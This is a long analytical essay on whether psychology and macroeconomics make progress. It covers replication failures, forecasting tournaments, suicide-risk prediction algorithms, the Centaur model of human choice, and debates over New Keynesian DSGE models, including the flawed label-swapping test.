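The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends the field in Astral Codex Ten's *Psychology Research Is Mostly Fine*, arguing that the replication crisis mainly hit social psychology, especially *social priming*, the study of how trivial cues supposedly have large effects on behaviour. Social psychology is one chapter of 16 in a standard introductory textbook, and priming does not appear in it. The 2015 results support part of this, because social psychology did half as well as cognitive psychology. But cognitive psychology still had a 50% failure rate, and the typical effect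 across the discipline shrank by more than half, so "mostly fine" is too generous.

Alexander changed the argument a week later, after readers pointed to failures elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *The Beauty Of Settled Science* distinguishes new research from settled science, such as the separate systems for short-term and long-term memory. This is more convincing, because a newly published result in any field is a poor guide to what the field knows. But it is a little too easy to call whatever survives "settled". Alexander admits that priming had hundreds of studies behind it before it collapsed, and that people once thought Freud was settled too. Several of his examples, such as the brain receptors that psychedelic drugs act on, belong as much to pharmacology as to psychology.

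Alexander and Mastroianni disagree less than they seem to. Alexander mostly asks whether psychology contains true findings, which it plainly does, while Mastroianni asks whether those findings accumulate.

### Whether theory is the missing part

One possible reason findings in psychology may not accumulate is that psychologists have no shared theory. In 2019 Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued that without one, researchers cannot tell which results should surprise them. For example, in a 1996 study of priming, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Had the students walked faster, someone could have explained that too, by saying that thoughts of ageing made them want to feel young. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed people with infrared sensors and found no slowing. Some of the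 slowing reappeared when experimenters who expected it timed people with stopwatches.

Economists have the kind of shared theory that Muthukrishna and Henrich want, but their papers replicated no more often than psychologists' in the 2026 project. That comparison rests on only 24 economics papers, but it suggests that theory does not protect a field from small samples or the selective publication of exciting results. Weber and Ebbinghaus also made lasting findings without needing a deep theory. Theory seems instead to provide a way for one finding to lead to the next, which Meehl found lacking.

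Psychology does have a few theories that work this way. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when something surprises them:

change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what all the cues together predicted)

Suppose a rat has learned separately that a light and a tone each signal one shock. The experimenter now presents the light and tone together, followed by a single shock. The rat expects two shocks but gets one, so under the rule it should come to fear each cue less, even though a shock has followed both every time. Experiments with rats confirmed this counterintuitive prediction. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found dopamine-releasing brain cells in monkeys that behave much like the bracketed term in the formula. The cells fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly and less when expected juice fails to come.

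Lakatos would have called this progressive, and it began with psychologists studying behaviour. The rule also implies that an animal will learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the outcome. Textbooks treat this effect, known as blocking, as firmly established, but in 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments that failed to produce it.

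## How well psychologists predict what people will do

Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts what a rat will do in a laboratory. Journalists and governments usually want psychologists to predict something harder, such as how a pandemic will affect the public's mood or which patients are in danger. Researchers now sometimes collect such predictions before the event and score them, as meteorologists do. They have run most of these exercises only once, so the results show how accurate the predictions were but not whether psychologists are getting better at predicting.

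### The pandemic

In the spring of 2020, newspapers often asked psychologists how Covid-19 would affect people. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues collected 719 of the psychologists' judgments for *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023). Nearly half came with no justification, and only about a fifth of the justifications mentioned research.

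The team then asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, from dozens of countries and 394 members of the American public whether things like depression, loneliness and violent crime would rise or fall in the United States. The scientists got the direction right 50.5% of the time for changes over six months, about the same as guessing, and 35.1% of the time for changes over a year. The lay people did about as well, and scientists were no more accurate on subjects they had trained in.

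The one-year figure is weaker evidence of poor prediction than it seems, because it covers only five trends and people tended to make the same mistakes. For example, only 9% of the scientists correctly predicted whether depression would rise or fall. When hundreds of people make the same wrong guess, it is closer to one failure than to hundreds. The starting point was also unusual, since many Americans were already under lockdown when the scientists made their predictions.

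To check whether anyone could have foreseen how the pandemic would go, the researchers asked another group of scientists that autumn what had already happened over the previous six months. These scientists were right 51.9% of the time. Much of the data was not yet available, but they evidently could not work out from their theories how people had reacted.

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) ran a fairer test, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. It gave 86 teams of scientists 39 months of American data on 12 trends, including life satisfaction, racial bias and support for the two main parties, and asked for monthly forecasts for the next year. It compared these forecasts with those from three simple rules: the past average, a random walk and a straight line through past data. On average, the scientists' forecasts were clearly better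 than all three rules for only one trend. On eight trends they did no better than 802 lay people who had seen the same data.

The tournament ran again six months later with 120 teams, and the scientists beat all three rules on five trends. When teams that took part twice forecast the same six months again, their error was about 22% lower. But teams revising an earlier forecast did no better than newcomers, so the improvement probably came from six more months of data rather than from learning from mistakes.

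About half the teams used only theory or intuition, and in the first tournament they did no better than lay people. Teams that used past data did better, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Having published research on the subject also helped a little.

### Suicide

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2016), by the psychologist Joseph Franklin and colleagues, pooled 365 studies from the previous fifty years. In each study, researchers measured something about people, such as hopelessness or past self-harm, and followed them to see who later considered, attempted or died by suicide. The predictions were only slightly better than chance and had not improved over the fifty years.

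This is some of the critics' best evidence, but the weak predictions partly reflect researchers' lack of imagination. Nearly 80% of the tests were of the same five broad kinds of risk factor, and few studies combined several factors. Testing the same factors one at a time will continue to produce weak predictions.

Franklin expected computers to do better by combining hundreds of factors. In the Medical Xpress article *After decades of research, science is no better able to predict suicidal behaviors* (2016), Franklin said early algorithms were more than 80% accurate and that accurate large-scale prediction might come "in the very near future".

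But accuracy of 80% can mean very little when an event is rare. About 2% of patients die by suicide in the year after they leave hospital following self-harm, so someone who predicted that none would die by suicide would be about 98% accurate. Researchers therefore usually report *sensitivity*, the share of actual cases that an algorithm flags as high-risk, and *specificity*, the share of everyone else that it leaves unflagged.

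*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who died by suicide (sensitivity) and correctly rated 95% of the others low-risk (specificity). If a hospital used a typical algorithm on 10,000 patients who had harmed themselves, 200 of whom would die by suicide within a year, it would flag 90 of those 200 and 490 of the others. About 16% of the flagged patients would die by suicide, and more than half of the suicides would be among patients rated low-risk. In the general population, where suicide is much rarer, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged people would die by suicide within a year.

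Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than the old questionnaires and too inaccurate for deciding who gets treatment. The second conclusion is debatable. In the example, flagged patients are nearly eight times as likely to die as the average patient. The review also cites a simulation in which giving CBT to flagged patients could be cost-effective if the algorithm had at least 36% sensitivity and 95% specificity, as the typical algorithm does. The reviewers object that most people who need help would still go without it.

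*Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* is more hopeful. One of its main examples is Gregory Simon and colleagues' study of nearly three million American patients. Of the suicides within 90 days of a mental health visit, 48% followed visits that their model rated in the riskiest 5%. But the model was a form of logistic regression, a decades-old method, applied to far more data than earlier researchers had.

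Newer methods seem to add little. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* compared methods by how often they gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen adolescent who had attempted suicide than to one who had not. The best machine-learning method did so 86.7% of the time and logistic regression 86.4%. Any progress since 2016 has probably come from larger records and from combining risk factors, and little of it from a better theory of why people kill themselves.

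### How children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand American children since their births around 2000, with many more born to unmarried parents than in the population at large. By the time the children were nine, researchers had recorded almost 13,000 facts about each family. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe a contest to predict six outcomes at age 15:

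- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it faced
- whether the main carer had been laid off
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

The 160 teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. This was an out-of-sample test, the kind on which formulas for matching patients to therapies had lost most of their apparent accuracy. The organisers scored predictions by R², which here is the skill score measured against always guessing the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. Two-day forecasts of hurricane tracks score roughly 0.92 against a more demanding baseline.

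A regression with four variables did nearly as well as the winners. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or a close proxy for it, measured at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so a more sophisticated method would probably not have helped much.

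Researchers had already published more than 750 articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile the articles with the poor predictions. Researchers may understand children's lives much less well than they thought. Prediction may be a bad measure of understanding. Or researchers' knowledge may be correct but incomplete, because it does not explain why lives are so hard to predict.

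Some of the same researchers then looked for that explanation in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023). They interviewed 40 of the families and divided prediction error into two parts. One part would remain even if researchers made the best possible use of the facts they had recorded. For instance, the facts recorded when a child was nine may give no sign that a parent would die three years later. The other part comes from having too few families to find the best prediction rule, and it is the only part that more families would reduce.

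The organisers might also have chosen six unusually hard outcomes by chance. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* by predicting 484 outcomes in the same study, with thousands of models for each. The median R² was 0.03. The median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

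A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's biological parents were married (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, machine learning scored nearly twice as high as a one-variable regression, but a regression using the child's sex and height at age nine did just as well.

### Who will have a baby

The Fragile Families data cover only a few thousand families, so a much larger sample might have helped. In Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They trained some models on a survey of just under 1,000 people and others on government records of about four million. The organisers scored the predictions with F1, which is 1 for perfect prediction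 and falls when a model misses births or predicts births that do not happen.

| Prediction based on | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| People's stated plans to have children | 0.64 | – |
| The best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated limit set by chance in conception and pregnancy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best survey model found 66% of the people who went on to have a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Part of its advantage came from births being more common in the survey sample, but it also had smaller errors when the organisers tested both models on the same people.

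The survey asked people whether they wanted children and when, but the government records did not include this information. Asking about people's intentions improved predictions more than having data on four thousand times as many people. This supports psychologists' view that intentions matter, though someone without training in psychology could also have thought to ask about them.

The survey model is still below the estimated limit, so better data or methods might improve it. However, one of the most modern methods, a language model trained on life histories written as text, scored 0.57 on the government records, slightly below the 0.59 of an established method that combines many decision trees.

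### The results of experiments

Researchers are better at predicting the results of one another's experiments. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues set up a *prediction market* for some of the replications in Nosek's project. Researchers traded shares that paid out only if a finding replicated, so the price of a share estimated the probability that it would. The market correctly predicted the outcomes of 71% of the 41 replications that were finished in time. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 replications from four projects and found that markets had been right 73% of the time. About half the findings had replicated, so tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. The result is encouraging, but it also raises the question of why journals published so many findings that other researchers could tell were unlikely to replicate.

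In a study published in 2018, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of a new experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and different groups were given different incentives, such as pay per point or a donation to charity. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But the most cited experts did no better than the others, and people with no academic training were about as good as the experts at ranking the incentives by effectiveness.

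Forecasts of everyday behaviour are less impressive. In the gym study that Mastroianni cites, outside judges could not predict which programmes would work best.

Language models can now make such forecasts too. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 descriptions of 70 survey experiments on Americans and asked it how people would respond. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation was just as strong for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so it could not simply have memorised the results. But it tended to overestimate the effects, and it did considerably worse on large studies that tested many treatments at once, especially those in the field. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

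### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to predict behaviour in experiments is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* in 2025. They took Llama, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and trained it further on written records of psychology experiments. Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, puts the total at more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each record gives the instructions and what the participant saw and chose at each step. Centaur learned to predict each choice from everything before it in the record, including the participant's earlier choices.

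The team then tested the model on people whose records it had not seen. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, the model predicted individual choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also did well when the team changed the story or structure of a task, and on some tasks of an entirely new kind. Binz's team called it a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

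Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was using the instructions at all. They took the four tasks on which it did best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to press J every time. In both cases, Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of choices, with no description of the task, it still beat those models on two. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but Liu and Ding think it also relies heavily on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice or to alternate.

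The result with the false instructions is weaker evidence than it looks. If the record shows someone pressing various keys, it is sensible to predict that they will keep doing so, whatever the instructions say. Someone trying to predict the choices accurately should therefore ignore the instructions, although someone pretending to be a participant should follow them. The test with only the choices is more informative, and it counts against the older psychological models as much as against Centaur. On two tasks, those models did worse than a program that had not been told what the task was, which suggests that they fail to capture simple habits in how people choose.

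Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, looked for things Centaur can do that people can't. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's. Most people can repeat back about seven digits, and Centaur managed as many as 256. These differences may not matter for predicting choices in experiments like those in Centaur's training data, but a theory of the mind should get human memory and reaction times right.

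### Whether prediction without explanation is progress

There is a good case for counting Centaur as progress, because Kuhn expected later theories to predict more accurately than earlier ones, and Centaur does. It also shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable in principle. If an existing theory predicts choices much less accurately than Centaur, the choices must follow some pattern that the theory leaves out.

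Binz and colleagues give an example of how psychologists could use this. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team used another language model to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

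The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In these cases people had often followed a reliable expert even though the other product had more good ratings. So they changed the rule to weigh both considerations, and it scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. Unlike Centaur, the new rule is short enough for anyone to understand and test. But the researchers found it by studying the same choices they used to score it, so it still needs to predict choices in a new experiment.

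Critics object that predicting behaviour does not amount to having a theory of it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur includes no mechanism for how people think. It also argues that the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not the data came from people. If so, Centaur's success rules out very little about the human mind, and Popper made a similar complaint about Freud's theories. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a program that reproduces people's choices must resemble the way they think. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets well although it wrongly placed the Earth at the centre.

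Each side is right about a different kind of progress. Centaur is progress in prediction, at least for choices in laboratory tasks, but it becomes progress in explanation only when someone uses it to find a rule that passes a new test. Meteorologists have less reason than psychologists to worry about AI predictions they do not fully understand, because they already know the physics of the atmosphere, while psychologists have no comparable theory of the mind.

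## What DSGE models explain about the economy

Centaur predicts choices without explaining them. Economists who build DSGE models, by contrast, are mostly modest about their forecasts but say the models explain why recessions happen and what an untried policy would do. Robert Lucas gave the reason for wanting such models in a paper that, according to *Critique and consequence* (Sargent, 2024), he first presented in the spring of 1973.

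### The Lucas critique

Suppose unemployment is 5% whenever inflation matches what people expected. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, because firms mistake rising prices for strong demand and hire more workers. For years inflation varies around 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who plots the data will find that unemployment reliably equals 6% minus half the inflation rate. By this rule, 6% inflation should bring unemployment down to 3%, so the government aims for 6%. At first the plan works. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, firms stop being fooled, and unemployment goes back to 5% with inflation four points higher than before.

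The *Lucas critique* is that a relation economists observe under one policy may fail when the policy changes, because people adjust. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. In 1969 unemployment was 3.5% and consumer prices rose by about 5.5%. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and prices rose by about 9%.

Lucas did not think the problem mattered much for short-term forecasting. In the example, the economist's rule forecasts well until the government tries to exploit it. Economists also disagree about how much these relations shifted. According to Sargent, some researchers find that the shocks to the economy changed in size after the 1960s while the relations between its parts stayed fairly stable.

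*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposes repairing the existing models by assuming that the people in them have *rational expectations*, meaning that they forecast as well as anyone could with the information they have. Lucas and his allies wanted instead to start again from people's tastes and the available technology, which they thought a change of policy would not alter. Lucas also predicted that monetary policy affects output only when it takes people by surprise. That prediction "did not bear out" (Cochrane, 2023), but even economists who reject it now build models the way Lucas recommended.

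### From Kydland and Prescott to Smets and Wouters

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1982 model has a single household that stands for everyone. It lives forever, likes consuming, dislikes working, and knows how likely every future change in productivity is. When productivity drops temporarily, work pays less than it will later, so the household works less now and more later. In the model, this drop in work is a recession, and nobody is unemployed against their will. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models in Macroeconomics (DSGEs)* (2010), mocks the idea that the household regularly forgets how to make things and then remembers.

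Kydland and Prescott took most of the model's parameter values from other research instead of estimating the model in the usual way. They chose the size of the productivity shocks so that output varied as much as it did in the United States, then checked whether the model's other variables also behaved as they did in the data. As in the data, investment varied much more than output and consumption varied less, but hours of work varied less than in the data.

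A change in the world's monetary system gave economists evidence against models in which money has no real effects. In the early 1970s the rich countries stopped fixing their exchange rates. Michael Mussa showed in 1986 that *real* exchange rates, which compare what the same goods cost in different countries, became far more volatile at once. If firms adjusted their prices freely, a change in monetary arrangements shouldn't have had this effect. (Oleg Itskhoki and Dmitry Mukhin have since objected that sticky prices alone can't be the explanation, because consumption and output did not become more volatile at the same time.)

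New Keynesian modellers therefore kept the planning household but made prices slow to change. They mostly use Guillermo Calvo's 1983 assumption that only a random selection of firms can change their prices each period. In 2005 Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans added sticky wages and several other sources of delay. Their model could reproduce the finding from statistical studies that, after a surprise cut in interest rates, output rises gradually for about a year and a half and inflation takes even longer to peak.

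Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters estimated a similar model for the United States in 2007. It has 14 main equations and seven kinds of shock, and they fitted it to seven series of quarterly data: output, consumption, investment, hours worked, wages, inflation and the interest rate. Economists still use it as a standard. *Beyond Validity* (2026) uses it to generate 5,000 periods of artificial data in which the true effect of monetary policy is known, then checks whether popular statistical methods recover that effect. Some of the estimates are badly biased. The model is useful for this kind of test even if it is wrong about the real economy.

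### Three equations

The basic New Keynesian model is much smaller:

xₜ = Eₜxₜ₊₁ − σ(iₜ − Eₜπₜ₊₁) + dₜ

πₜ = βEₜπₜ₊₁ + κxₜ

iₜ = aπₜ + bxₜ

Here x is the *output gap*, the percentage by which output differs from what it would be if prices were flexible. π is inflation and i is the central bank's interest rate, both measured in percentage points from their normal levels. Eₜ means "what people expect, as of period t", so Eₜxₜ₊₁ is the output gap they expect in the next period.

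The first equation describes spending. People spend more today if they expect to be better off tomorrow, and less if the interest rate is high compared with expected inflation, because saving then pays better. σ measures how strongly they react to the interest rate, and d is a demand shock, such as a sudden wish to save. In the second equation, firms raise prices faster when they expect inflation or when demand is strong. β is slightly below 1 because firms care a little less about the future than the present, and κ is small if few firms can change their prices. The third equation is the central bank's rule for setting the interest rate, where a is its response to inflation and b is its response to output.

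Suppose a demand shock of −1 hits for one period and everyone expects things to be normal again in the next, so the expected terms are zero. With σ = 1, κ = 0.1, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, inflation is 0.1x, and the bank changes its rate by 1.5 × 0.1x + 0.5x = 0.65x. Putting that into the first equation gives x = −0.65x − 1, so 1.65x = −1 and output falls by about 0.61%.

If the bank responded more strongly to output, with b at 1.0, the same steps would give 2.15x = −1, and output would fall by only about 0.47%.

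| Central bank's policy | Output | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its rate alone for the period | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Response to output of 0.5 | −0.61 | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| Response to output of 1.0 | −0.47 | −0.05 | −0.53 |

An economist who had seen the economy only under the middle policy would have learned that a shock of this size lowers output by 0.61%, and would still predict 0.61% after the bank changed its rule.

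Expectations matter more when shocks last. If half of each period's shock carries over into the next, people expect more bad news and cut their spending at once. With β at 0.99, output then falls by 0.83% in the first period under the middle policy and 0.59% under the more active one.

But the active policy has a drawback. Suppose costs jump enough to push inflation up by one point if output stayed normal. Under the middle policy, inflation rises by 0.91 points and output falls by 0.91%. Under the active policy, output falls by only 0.70%, but inflation rises by 0.93 points. A central banker can use the model to weigh this trade-off before adopting either policy.

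### Whether the answers are right

The answers are only as reliable as the equations, and Blanchard calls two of the three "obviously false" as descriptions of reality. The spending equation assumes that people plan over their whole lives and can always borrow. The pricing equation relies on Calvo's lottery, in which firms must wait to be randomly selected before they can change a price, and real firms don't face that restriction.

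Physicists also use false assumptions, such as treating a planet as a single point, but this does little harm because a planet's size barely affects its orbit. In the New Keynesian model, the false assumptions sometimes determine the answer. Applying the spending equation repeatedly shows that today's output depends on the expected interest rate (after inflation) in every future period, with equal weight on each. So the model predicts that a promise to cut that rate by one point for a single quarter, five years from now, will raise output today by 1%, as much as an immediate cut would. With the numbers above, the promise raises inflation today by about 1.9 points, while an immediate cut raises it by 0.1. Hardly anyone believes these results, which Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson named the forward guidance puzzle in 2012, when central banks were making such promises.

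The pricing equation is itself subject to the Lucas critique. In 2018 Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and colleagues reported that American firms changed their prices more often during the high inflation of the late 1970s and early 1980s. So the share of firms that change their prices, which the model treats as fixed, depends partly on policy. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) makes a broader version of this criticism against the models that Lucas inspired.

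Sticky-price models have led to at least two surprising predictions of the kind Lakatos asked for, both about what happens when interest rates are near zero and the central bank can't cut them further. The first is that government spending raises output more than it usually does. In the one-period example, a boost to demand of 1 raises output by 0.61% if the bank raises its rate in response, but by 1% if the rate doesn't change. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo worked this out in a fuller model in 2011. Wataru Miyamoto and colleagues later estimated that in Japan each extra yen of government spending raised output by about 1.5 yen when rates were near zero, and by about 0.6 yen at other times. Valerie Ramey and Sarah Zubairy found more mixed results for the United States.

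The other prediction is that an earthquake or an oil shortage raises output when the central bank's interest rate is stuck. Expected inflation rises, so borrowing costs less after inflation and people spend more. Johannes Wieland tested this with oil shocks and the 2011 earthquake in Japan, and reported in 2019 that output fell. This result counts against the standard model, but it is a good sign for the field, because the prediction was definite enough for economists to test it and find it wrong.

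### Households that differ

Much recent work tries to correct the spending equation. Under that equation, a household that lives forever and receives an unexpected $1,000 should save nearly all of it and spend the interest, perhaps $10 a quarter. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles found that households spent between 20% and 40% of their 2001 US federal tax rebates on non-durable goods within about three months.

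*Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian* (HANK) models replace the single household with many, which have different incomes and savings and can't borrow freely. Some spend most of their income as they receive it, and others have savings they can't easily reach. Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante published one of the best-known examples in 2018. In a single-household model, a cut in interest rates raises consumption almost entirely because saving becomes less attractive. In their model, most of the increase comes from people spending the extra income they earn as the cut creates jobs and raises wages.

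In the usual single-household model, a tax rebate that the government will recover through later taxes has no effect, because the household saves it to pay those taxes. In a HANK model, the rebate raises spending by an amount that depends on who gets it. Alisdair McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson showed in 2016 that uncertain incomes and limits on borrowing also make promises about interest rates far in the future much less powerful, which removes a good part of the forward guidance puzzle.

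On Dellsén's account, this is progress in understanding because the models now agree with independent evidence on how people spend. Laudan would also call it progress, since economists can use the models to study questions about inequality that the older ones left out. It is less clear how much this changes the picture of recessions. Violante raised the subject at a 2025 conference. According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, Blanchard replied that unequal households obviously matter for some questions but that economists needed more research to know how much they matter in general. Blanchard would like the basic model to include just two kinds of household, one of which spends all its income, and to let people pay less attention to the distant future. These changes would add two numbers to the model's three equations.

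### Swapping the labels

In 2022 Shalizi and Daniel McDonald, also a statistician, reported a simple test of the Smets–Wouters model. If a model describes how the economy works, each variable has its own role, so feeding in wages in place of inflation should produce nonsense. In *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks* (2022), Shalizi compares this to treating the hares as the predators in an ecologist's model of hares and lynxes.

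Seven data series can be matched to the model's seven variables in 5,040 orders, only one of which is correct. McDonald and Shalizi fitted the model to the first 200 quarters of data under every order, then forecast the remaining 51 quarters. On one measure, which averages the proportional change in error across the seven series, 38% of the wrong orders forecast better than the right one. On another, which divides each series' squared error by its variance, 51% did. With the data in the right order, the model scored 1.39 on the second measure, which is worse than the score of about 1 from always guessing each series' average. The best wrong order scored 0.53.

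The model did better on the data used to fit it. None of the wrong orderings fitted the first 200 quarters better than the right one, on a measure that also rewards agreement with what economists believed beforehand. A defender can therefore say that the model does capture something specific to the economy it was built for. But fitting past data is the easier test for a model with so many adjustable parts. The forecasts came from a single stretch of history that included the recession of 2008–09. The correctly labelled model predicted a strong recovery that never came, and a scrambled one could beat it just by predicting something less dramatic.

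McDonald and Shalizi also asked how well anyone could estimate the model if it were exactly true. They used it to generate artificial data, fitted it to those data and compared the estimates with the true values. Even with more than two centuries of data, many estimates were still wrong. The estimate of how readily people work more when wages rise was about 93% too low. Forecasts stopped improving after about a hundred years of data. Only about seventy years of comparable data exist for the real economy, which changed over that period.

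The economist Alex Tabarrok was impressed by the result. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022), he compares it to mixing up the masses of Jupiter and Venus and getting better predictions of the planets' movements. DSGE modellers were less impressed, and some checked the code. Josh Brault found two mistakes, which he described in a thread that the Japanese blog himaginary (2022) reproduces. The program multiplied each shock by its standard deviation twice, so a shock meant to have a standard deviation of 0.4 had one of 0.16, and the simulated economy fluctuated far too little. The statisticians had complained that their estimates of the shocks' standard deviations were wrong, but the estimates were close to the squares of the intended values, which were the actual standard deviations in the faulty data. The program also used one number for two different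 quantities, the response of interest rates to inflation and the share of firms' costs that is fixed.

Shalizi admitted in December 2022 that the bugs affect all the paper's numerical results, including the 38% and the 51%, and promised to rerun everything. By July 2026 the post still gave no corrected figures. Shalizi expects the general pattern to survive, because the older Kydland–Prescott model behaved the same way when he and his coauthor ran it with standard software. That is some evidence, but nobody defends the Kydland–Prescott model any more, and its results don't establish that the pattern holds for the 2007 model.

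Other evidence on whether economists can estimate these models is mixed. Users of Dynare, the most popular DSGE software, discussed the test in a forum thread, *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*. One pointed out that Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe had run a similar exercise on another model in 2012 and that it had worked. Another said that modellers already know some parameters can't be estimated, and fix them in advance. *Fast Simulation-Based Bayesian Estimation of Heterogeneous and Representative Agent Models* (2022) used neural networks to estimate the Smets–Wouters parameters from artificial data and got several right, including capital's share of income and the fixed costs. *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models* (2024) estimated the model from real data without assuming that it is true. The estimates were similar to the usual ones, but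 the margins of error were almost always larger.

The label-swapping test is a good idea even if the reported results are later revised. It takes little effort, anyone can apply it to a model they favour, and a model that describes real causes ought to pass easily.

### Romer, Stiglitz and the defence

Paul Romer's complaint about imaginary shocks is partly about circular reasoning. Modellers can't observe a shock to productivity or to people's patience, so they infer it from the movements in output and spending that it is supposed to explain. Uneasy Money's *Paul Romer on Modern Macroeconomics, Or, the “All Models Are False” Dodge* (2016) calls this Romer's most effective point. The model assumes that its shocks are unrelated to one another, which allows a partial check. Pagan and Wickens (2019) propose testing whether this still holds for the shocks modellers recover after fitting the model.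 If the "productivity" shocks tend to coincide with the "patience" shocks, something the model leaves out is probably causing both.

Romer's other main criticism concerns *identification*, or whether the data can distinguish one explanation from another. If a price rises and sales fall, production may have become more expensive, but customers may also have lost interest, and the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed. The same problem arises many times in a model with dozens of unknown numbers, so the modeller has to bring in information from elsewhere.

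DSGE modellers usually use *Bayesian* estimation, in which they state a plausible range for each number beforehand and let the data shift it. Suppose the modeller starts with 1.5, give or take 0.1, and the data alone point to 2.5, give or take 0.3. The combined estimate is 1.6. A reader who sees only the 1.6 may think the data support the theory, when they mostly conflict with it. VoxEU reports that in practice the starting ranges often have more influence than the data. Romer objects to hiding how much of the answer comes from outside information, not to using such information. Modellers can meet that objection fairly easily by also showing the estimate from the data alone.

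Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, argued in 2017 that the whole approach started from the wrong assumptions. The standard models left out banks, unequal incomes and the ways people mislead one another or misjudge the future, all central to the crisis of 2008. They also treated recessions as caused by outside shocks, though the boom in housing and risky lending came from within the economy.

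Christiano, Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt published the best-known defence of DSGE models in 2018. An early draft called people who dislike the models "dilettantes". They grant that their models did not predict the crisis, but say that hardly anyone else had realised how vulnerable lightly regulated lenders were to a run. They reply to Stiglitz that many DSGE models already contain the features he says are missing, including risky lending and unequal households. They also argue that someone has to weigh a policy's effects against one another. Since nobody can experiment on a whole economy, they say, economists must experiment on models, and using a DSGE model at least means writing down their assumptions. They would rather have a wise central banker than a DSGE model, but they would like the banker to have a model too.

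Stiglitz was probably too sweeping about what the models can include. Some evidence also supports the financial part of the defence. In 2015 Del Negro, Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide took a pre-crisis type of model that included risky lending and estimated it on data up to the third quarter of 2008. When they added that autumn's jump in borrowing costs, the model predicted a deep slump with only a modest fall in inflation, which is roughly what followed. Many economists had thought such a slump should have lowered inflation much more. But the three chose this model after learning that lending mattered, and somebody choosing in 2007 might have picked one without risky lending.

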